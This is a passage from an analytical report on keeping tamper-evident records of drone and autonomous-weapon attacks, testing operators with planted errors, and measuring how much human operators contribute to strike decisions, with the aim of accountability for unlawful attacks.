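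Jamming can cut off an attack drone's video in the last seconds before impact. If the drone's software then guides it to the target, the console's record ends before the part of the attack that investigators may most need to see. The drone could store those seconds itself, but the explosion would destroy the recording. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fiber-optic cable, which jammers can't affect, so their operators often have video until impact.

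The crash-survivable recorders on airliners weigh about ten pounds, more than many small attack drones can carry, so it makes more sense to keep the main record at the console. But drone crews are valuable targets too. If the console is destroyed an hour after an attack, the record is lost unless someone has already copied it elsewhere.

Limited bandwidth makes copying harder, but some data need very little of it. Suppose a console takes five gaze readings a second, each of 20 bytes, and video from one screen uses three million bits a second. The video then needs 3,750 times as much capacity as the gaze data, which use only 800 bits a second. A unit with a poor connection could send its approvals, times and gaze readings immediately and store the video to send later. Video from four such screens would take up about 43 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift, which fits on an ordinary memory card,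 so a weak radio link justifies sending the video to headquarters late but not failing to store it on the console.

Secrecy limits who may see a surviving record. Video of an attack can reveal how well a sensor works at night, and a target file can expose an informant. These are legitimate reasons to keep some records from the public, but not from an investigator with security clearance.

An enemy could also capture the data. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone and later broadcast footage that it said came from the aircraft's memory. An enemy that captured a console might learn which targets a force looks for and how long its operators take to decide. Encryption reduces the risk. A force may also want equipment to erase itself if the enemy is about to take it, but this could destroy evidence of an unlawful attack. Erasing the data would be much less suspicious if the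 force kept a second copy somewhere safe.

The hardest problem is that the state usually holds the record of an attack for which it may be responsible. Tesla was in a similar position, but a court could order it to produce data, and the NTSB is independent of carmakers. People harmed by a military strike seldom have such a court or investigator to turn to. In 2017 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by relatives of two Yemeni men killed in a 2012 drone strike. The court held that judges couldn't second-guess such a decision by the executive branch, so the case ended before the relatives could demand the strike's records. More than four months after Minab, lawmakers were still asking for the Pentagon's findings.

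Armed forces sometimes release damaging evidence about themselves, as the American military did after Uruzgan. But the military chose what to release and when, and the victims' families had no way to check what it had left out.

### Ukraine's video-verified strikes

Combat sometimes produces plenty of data. Ukraine's government counted about 820,000 video-confirmed drone hits in 2025. Ukrainian units upload footage of their strikes. Officials check the footage and award points that the units can exchange for drones and other equipment. Under a scale published in 2025, destroying a tank earned 40 points and damaging one earned 20.

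This shows that an army under constant attack can collect and review huge amounts of video, and that soldiers will keep careful records if they get something in return. Ukrainian commanders have used the results to learn which drones and tactics work.

But units earn points for hits, so they have more reason to record a successful attack than one they called off. The collection would therefore overrepresent cases in which the operator went ahead. The points also give units an incentive to choose targets by their point value, claim a vehicle that another unit has already disabled, or leave out footage that could lead to awkward questions. The government can change the point values to serve its priorities, and it has offered far more points for capturing a soldier than for killing one, which may save lives.

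The video is better evidence of what a drone hit than of why the operator attacked it. A clip may begin after the operator has decided to attack, with the target already in the center of the picture. To learn about the decision, an investigator would need the earlier footage, the radio traffic and whatever the operator knew about the area.

Strike video can still be powerful evidence of a crime. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry examined hundreds of publicly available videos of Russian drone attacks in and around Kherson, along with interviews with residents. It concluded that Russian forces had deliberately attacked civilians there. Channels linked to the attackers had posted some of the footage. Investigators can't count on such posts, because a force that expected an inquiry would be less likely to publish the evidence.

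### Why car regulators can compare more cases

NHTSA could question what "hands on" meant because it had data from hundreds of Autopilot crashes. Since 2021 it has also required carmakers to report serious crashes if partial automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB.

The figures can't be used to rank manufacturers, because they depend heavily on how a company finds out about crashes. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents through telematics. Ford's telematics didn't report whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB called. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require cars with partial automation to notify their makers automatically.

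Even incomplete car data have advantages over most military data. Thousands of drivers use the same software on similar roads. Attacks are fewer and more varied, and the enemy changes its behavior in response to them. The attacking force may also never learn who was in a building it destroyed.

Small numbers make good results hard to interpret. If a force thoroughly investigates 300 attacks and finds no wrongly chosen targets, the true error rate could still be about 1%, because a system with that rate would make no mistakes in 300 attacks about 5% of the time. Ukraine has more than enough strikes for this kind of analysis, but it would need an independent check of who or what each drone hit, including in places that Russia controls.

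Armed forces could get closer to the carmakers' position by adding data from exercises and simulations, in which they know the right answer, and by pooling data with allies that use the same system. However, operators may behave differently in exercises and simulations because no lives are at risk, and secrecy makes pooling difficult.

### Recording duties for weapons

No general rule of the law of war requires a force to record how an operator decided to attack. States must investigate suspected war crimes, and commanders must report breaches, but these duties don't specify what a console should store.

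American policy comes somewhat closer. The 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for systems to be "traceable", with auditable methods, data sources and design documents. These would help an investigator learn how engineers built a system, but a force could satisfy the principle without keeping any data from an attack.

The treaty under which states have been negotiating in Geneva already requires two kinds of records, though neither concerns an operator's judgment. One protocol requires parties to record where they lay mines. Another requires them to record, as far as practicable, the explosive weapons they use, so that people can clear unexploded ones afterwards. These duties were presumably easier to accept because a minefield map saves lives after a war without revealing who made a mistake.

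The 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons that the treaty's parties adopted in 2019 call for accountability within a chain of human command but don't mention logs or records. The decision of November 2026 also doesn't settle whether countries must keep attack records. Any international duty to do so would have to come from the talks that follow, where the countries with the most to record can block it.

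## Records and tests designed for weapon decisions

In 2013, researchers proposed a way to seal attack records against later changes. Armed forces could test operators with recommendations known to be wrong, much as airports test baggage screeners. A sealed record can show that someone gave a command, and a test can show how often an operator catches mistakes. Showing that the operator used judgment in a particular attack is harder and depends mostly on what the record contains.

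### Sealing the record of an attack

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) wrote *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers that campaigns for limits on military robots. They wanted a treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves but still allow remotely controlled ones. The same machine can be either kind, depending on its software. Armed forces would not want inspectors to read the code, and could load a different version after the inspectors left. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed checking after an attack whether a person had controlled the weapon.

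Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, describes a slightly updated version. It would work like this:

1. The console records the video and other data on the operator's screen, the commands, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. Physical keys could hold these codes, and the weapon would not work without them.
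2. For each attack, the armed force keeps the part of the recording from just before the operator selects the target until shortly after the command to attack. It stores this in a "black box" under its own control.
3. The console computes a short code, called a hash, from the recording. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open for anyone to examine, stores the hash with the time of the command.
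4. The weapon stores its own record, such as when it fired, and a hash of that record. The console also sends its hash and time to the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organization collect the hashes and times during visits or over a secure link. They don't collect the recordings.
6. Months later, the inspectors ask for the full recordings of some attacks, which they choose at random or because something looked suspicious. They compute the hashes again and compare them with the ones they already have.

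Altmann expects the delay to last not much longer than a year, by which time the recordings should no longer matter to the fighting. A weapon that destroys itself in the attack would send its data to the console beforehand.

### How a hash works

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-line message or an hour of video. The same file always produces the same code, but changing a single pixel of the video produces a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that nobody can feasibly recover the file from its code or make a second file with the same code.

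Suppose an armed force records an attack on March 3, and the recording's hash begins with "7f3a". In September, an officer cuts out six seconds in which a child appears. The shortened file might have a hash beginning with "c41e". Inspectors who have had the original hash since March would know that someone had changed the file, but not what was missing.

This works only if someone outside the force holds a copy of the hash. Otherwise the force could edit the recording and compute a new hash to match. A hash can't restore a lost recording, but it shows that the recording existed. Tesla wrongly concluded that the car in the Benavides case had never sent its crash data, and a hash held by someone else would have exposed the mistake much sooner.

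### What a valid seal proves

If the hashes match, inspectors know the file has not changed since the console sealed it. If the command also came before the weapon fired, and the weapon has the console's hash, they have good evidence that the attack followed a command from that console. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove who gave the command. For example, one officer could lend another a key, and a video of the operator's hands would not show who the operator was.

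Their proposed treaty would require the commander not only to order the attack but also to have enough information to tell fighters from civilians "without relying on machine assessment". The operator might have to take one deliberate action to select the target and another to start the attack. Inspectors could confirm both actions from the recording, but not whether the commander had relied on the machine. An operator who glanced at each of 40 recommendations and then waited for the approval button to unlock would still produce 40 valid records.

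A seal therefore protects the evidence in a recording but can't make weak evidence stronger. A trustworthy copy of the operator's screen is still useful, because investigators could see whether a warning was visible before the attack and know that nobody had added or removed it since.

The proposal is for operators who approve each attack. Gubrud and Altmann would not accept a supervisor with a veto instead, except for defenses against incoming missiles and shells, and even these would have to wait for a human decision for as long as they safely could. A force could use the same technique to seal a supervisor's screen or the settings of a weapon activated in advance. Sealing the settings would keep anyone from rewriting the limits an officer chose before an attack that went wrong.

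### Secrecy, staged recordings and missing attacks

A hash could reveal the contents of a short text entry if an enemy can guess the entry. If a file contained only one of 50 types of target, for example, the enemy could compute all 50 hashes and see which one matched. An armed force could prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before computing the hash, and keeping the number secret until an inspection. Guessing isn't a serious problem for video, which contains too much unpredictable detail.

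The full recording is more sensitive, even a year later. Gubrud and Altmann would let the state "selectively reveal verified details". But if a single hash covers the whole recording, inspectors need the whole recording to check it. The force could instead hash the video, map, radio traffic and commands separately, then release only some of them.

Under selective disclosure, the force could withhold the radio traffic in which an observer warned about a family. The inspectors would still know that the radio file existed. They could insist on choosing which parts to examine, or send someone with a security clearance to examine the rest at a military base.

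A hash also doesn't show whether a recording was staged. Software could choose the targets while someone sat at the console and pressed a button on cue. If the button press came before the weapon fired, all the times and hashes would look right.

Inspectors would need evidence from outside the recording to expose this. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, suggests looking for weapons that react faster than a person could, or swarms too large for people to control. Investigators can also examine crashed drones. If a drone seems unable to receive commands, that would be strong evidence that it was autonomous. The lack of a specialized AI chip would be strong evidence against autonomy.

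Suppose 200 drones attack different vehicles within ten seconds, and the force produces recordings from 12 consoles. If an operator needs at least five seconds for each attack, 12 operators could have directed at most 24 attacks, which leaves 176 unexplained. This test is much weaker for a single attack that takes ten minutes, because the person at the console has time to appear to be directing it. Kallenborn also cautions that a large group of drones might be following routes programmed in advance, and that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves.

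Inspectors who choose attacks at random can choose only from those on their list. Attacks by a weapon without a glass box would never appear there, so inspectors would need witnesses, satellite images or wreckage to discover them. The hashes also don't show where an attack took place. If villagers reported a strike at 10:42, the force could hand over a genuine recording of another attack from the same minute. The inspectors would then have to compare the buildings in the video with those in the village.

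Altmann accepts that researchers still need to study ways of cheating and to develop and test the equipment. He argues that the cost would be small, because armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks, and that the main obstacle is a lack of political will. He seems right about the obstacle, since the Geneva decision of November 2026 did not create an organization to hold the hashes. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold them before there is a treaty. A government could also start by sending its hashes to a domestic court or independent inspector.

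### Measuring the operator's share of the outcome

A force with thousands of reliable records could look for patterns in them. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to outcomes. Their measure is based on how uncertain the outcome remains to someone who already knows what the machine recommended.

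The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty as a number. If *p* is the probability of each possible outcome *z*, the entropy of the outcome *Z* is:

*H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)*

Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a weapon that labels each object as a target or not, the operator's share is:

*Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)*

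Here *Z* is whether an attack takes place, *Y* is the machine's recommendation, and *H(Z | Y)* is the uncertainty about the attack that remains once the recommendation is known. The result ranges from 0, if the recommendation completely determines the outcome, to 1, if it makes no difference.

Suppose a system recommends attacking in half of all cases and holding fire in the rest, and the operator always has the final say. In each row of the table, attacks take place in half the cases, so *H(Z)* is 1 and the score equals the remaining uncertainty.

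| What the operator does | Score |
|---|---|
| Always agrees | 0 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |
| Reverses a random 10% of each type of recommendation | 0.47 |
| Reverses only wrong recommendations, which make up 10% of each type | 0.47 |
| Ignores the recommendation and tosses a coin | 1 |

The 0.47 comes from a 90% chance of agreeing and a 10% chance of reversing: −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47.

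The score can't show whether the operator used judgment. An operator who carefully checks a system that is always right will always agree with it and score 0. Someone who reverses recommendations at random scores the same as someone who catches every mistake, and someone who decides by coin toss scores highest. Douer and Meyer designed the measure to estimate a person's causal influence, not the quality of their thinking.

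It is more useful for deciding whether a planned role gives the operator any real influence. In Douer and Meyer's model of a weapon, the operator makes the best possible use of the machine's advice. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the share is close to 0. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile".

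They also found that an operator who approves attacks and one who supervises with a veto can have the same share, because both receive the same information. However, their model leaves out time, and a supervisor with too little time may have no influence.

A low share is also a weak reason to remove the operator, because the measure doesn't account for the stakes. If the system in the example made a mistake only once in 500 cases, an operator who caught every mistake would score about 0.02, even though one of those mistakes might have killed a family if the operator had missed it.

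Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model in two laboratory experiments where people classified items with a machine's help. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants contributed and how much they thought they contributed, except when people who were bad at the task had a much better machine to help them. These people relied on the machine too little, so they contributed more than they should have. A high contribution score can therefore be a sign that an operator is interfering too much.

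### Scoring a single decision

An inquiry usually concerns one attack, and one event isn't enough to estimate the probabilities needed to calculate entropy. Douer and Meyer (2023) offer two other measures for single events in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the second scores how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew.

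In one example, an alarm system reports a signal. Based on the alarm alone, the chance that the signal is real is 72%. Based on the operator's own observation alone, it is 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%. The operator rejects the alarm and turns out to be wrong. Even so, the operator's share of the information is 79%, and the decision gets the maximum score for reasonableness. This is sensible because the score is based on what the operator knew at the time.

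Applying the reasonableness score to an attack would require someone to put a number on every outcome. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an object is a rocket launcher and a 10% chance that it is a civilian truck. An analyst assigns +10 to destroying a launcher, −20 to leaving one alone, +10 to sparing a civilian truck and −10 to hitting one. The expected value is 8 for attacking and −17 for holding fire, so attacking is the reasonable choice. If the analyst changes the value of hitting a civilian truck to −300, the expected value of attacking falls to −21 and holding fire becomes the better choice.

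The law of war doesn't provide these numbers, so the score would depend heavily on who chose them. The score also rates the action and not the thinking behind it, so an operator who chose the better option by guessing would get the maximum score.

### Testing operators with planted errors

A more direct approach is to check whether operators catch mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses how to test the human oversight that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. The act does not cover systems used only for military purposes, but armed forces have a similar choice of methods.

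An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that the operator has had training. Or researchers could ask people to monitor a system for a set time and count how many wrong outputs they catch. Checklists are cheap, but someone can meet every item and still be bad at oversight. Experiments give better evidence, but they cost more, and the results may not apply elsewhere or after a software update. Langer and colleagues also point out that some requirements, such as fairness, have no agreed right answer to test against. For weapons, this would rule out many borderline questions about civilian harm, so a test should use clear factual errors, such as an ambulance that the system has labeled a military truck.

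Airports already run such tests, sometimes called seeded tests, on the people who examine baggage X-rays. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The system records whether the screener notices it, then shows them the result. Real bombs are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no practice or feedback. At many airports, screeners who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass a test before they can screen bags again.

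In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted threats on average. The researchers then asked 51 screeners to rate how realistic 600 of the images were. Of these images, 34% seemed unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. The share was 65% for images with loose items in a tray, but only 8% for those with a bag or suitcase.

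Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how often screeners would catch a real threat. The scores still seem useful for comparing screeners, since those with higher scores also tend to do better on a separate certification test.

An agency also has to collect complete results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, found that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had incomplete threat image results for every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. GAO later reported that in October 2016 the TSA issued new procedures for collecting them. The TSA had also found that pass rates in one of its covert testing programs, in which people try to carry banned items through checkpoints, were probably higher than real performance. It hired a contractor to check the tests independently. An armed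 force that tested its own operators would have a similar reason to use outside examiners.

### What a perfect test score proves

An operator who usually misses 10% of errors would still have about a 4% chance of catching all 30 errors in a test, because 0.9³⁰ is about 0.04. The table shows how high the true miss rate could still be, at 95% confidence, after a test with no misses, assuming the cases are independent.

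| Planted errors, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

If one recommendation in 50 is a planted error, an operator has to review 1,500 recommendations to meet 30 errors, and 15,000 to meet 300. Planting more errors would make the test quicker but less realistic. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people accept more wrong advice from a machine that is consistently accurate than from one whose accuracy varies. Operators may therefore do better in a test full of errors than with a system that is almost always right. The same finding suggests that planting errors could keep operators more alert.

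The errors also have to vary, because thirty mislabeled ambulances would mainly test whether an operator can recognize an ambulance. Examiners also need to count how many sound recommendations the operator refuses, since an operator who refuses every recommendation will catch every error.

Even an operator who misses only 2% of errors in tests may have been exhausted on the night of a disputed attack, so an inquiry would still need evidence from the attack itself.

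### The danger of testing during real operations

Testing an airport screener with a fake gun rarely does any harm. If the screener misses it, there is no gun on the plane, and if they report it, the worst result is usually an unnecessary search. In a weapon system, a planted error is a recommendation to attack something that the force must not attack. If the operator approves it, other software has to stop the weapon, and a fault in that software could kill people whom the system would never otherwise have recommended as targets.

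Operators might also behave differently if they knew about the tests. They might approve a doubtful recommendation, or hesitate over a real incoming missile, because they assumed it was probably fake. A fake target could also appear on a map shared with another unit, which might attack it.

Placing every fake target in the open sea would make the tests safer, but operators would soon learn to check the coordinates, just as screeners learn to recognize a badly placed gun. More realistic fakes would test operators better but could do more damage if something goes wrong.

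Armed forces could avoid much of this risk by testing people earlier in the process. An analyst who checks target files days before an attack could receive a test file with an outdated satellite image, and a supervisor could remove the file before anyone planned a strike. Operators could review altered recordings of past cases on a console with no connection to a weapon. But they would know that nobody could die, which might change how they behaved.

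People can take a simulation somewhat seriously. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that mistakes in their simulated drone strikes could mean killing children. Participants who at first thought the people in an image were civilians were less likely to change their answers than participants who at first thought the people were enemies. The researchers interpret this as reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

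That isn't enough to show that the results would hold in combat. The West Point cadets Kahn and colleagues tested typically spent 12 minutes on the survey and earned a little course credit for completing it. Their results are weak evidence of how an officer would perform ten hours into a night shift. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, has also cautioned against basing weapons tests on "realistic simulations".

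Bad simulator results are probably more convincing than good ones. An operator who keeps failing to notice ambulances in a quiet room, with plenty of time, is unlikely to do better under fire, but one who notices them all may still miss one in combat. A force could check this by comparing simulator scores with the mistakes that reviewers later find in real attacks, if there were enough of those mistakes to compare.

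### A sample attack record

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) finds broad agreement that human control of weapons requires accurate information, time to act and accountability, but no concrete way to apply these requirements. Designers of an attack record would have to turn them into specific entries.

Some useful entries come from civilian systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people record their own view before they see the machine's recommendation, and give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. It also recommends checking a sample of the cases where they agreed.

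Recording a person's first view makes the machine's influence visible, because the record shows what the person thought before and after the machine's advice. It won't stop people from deferring to the machine, though. Holbrook's participants gave their own answers first and still changed most of them when the robot disagreed.

Stated reasons are harder to interpret. *Robots in the moral loop* describes a field study of military ethical decisions in which some participants received advice from a robot. None mentioned following the advice blindly, and those who followed it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die. They may have reached the same conclusion independently, or found a reason after accepting the advice.

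The table shows an invented record of an attack that needed an operator's approval. The operator is watching a farm through a drone's camera when the system identifies a covered truck as a rocket launcher. The last column uses the four claims from the beginning of this report: that the operator was present, attended, understood and judged.

| Field | Entry | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The operator's key is in the console, and a camera shows hands on the controls. | Present |
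| Orders and settings | The commander allows attacks on launchers in this valley until 18:00. The record includes the order and the software version. | None about the operator |
| First view | 14:01:40: "Covered truck. Can't tell what is under the cover." | Attended |
| Recommendation | 14:02:00: "Rocket launcher, 91%. Attack." | None |
| Information shown | A recording of the whole screen. The civilian data dates from 09:30. | None alone, but shows what the operator could have known |
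| Gaze and actions | The operator looks at the civilian data for six seconds and replays the last five minutes of video. | Attended |
| Reason | 14:02:50: "Two people went into the house at 13:58. The civilian data is older than that." | Understood |
| Alternatives open | Refuse, wait, view the truck from another side, or use a smaller weapon. | None alone, but needed to assess judgment |
| Time available | At least 15 minutes, according to the unit's estimate. No other alerts. | None alone, but needed to assess judgment |
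| Decision | 14:03: holds fire and moves the drone. 14:09: sees launch rails under the cover and both people driving away. 14:10: approves the attack. | Understood and judged |
| Seal | The console sends a hash of the record to an outside body straight after the attack. | None, but protects the other entries |
| Later review | A second officer sees the same material without the decision and also chooses to wait. The operator caught 28 of 30 errors in a simulator. | Understood and judged, but only weakly |

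The best evidence of judgment is that the operator found a fact the recommendation didn't mention and delayed the attack because of it. An investigator can check the video to see whether two people entered the house. The entries for time and alternatives matter because they show the operator could have done something else. Those entries would count against an operator who had approved the attack at 14:02:10, because there was no need to hurry.

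A less eventful record would be harder to assess. Suppose the operator had looked at every panel for 50 seconds, written "launcher visible, no civilians seen" and approved the attack. If the video supported this, the record would be good evidence of attention and some evidence of understanding, but it wouldn't show whether the operator had exercised judgment. Many sound decisions would probably look like this, so a force shouldn't treat a lack of clear evidence of judgment as proof of misconduct. If it did, operators might learn to delay every attack and ask for a second view just to improve their records.

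When a missile defense crew has only a few seconds to act, the officer who authorized the attack in advance would have to supply the entries for reasons and alternatives.
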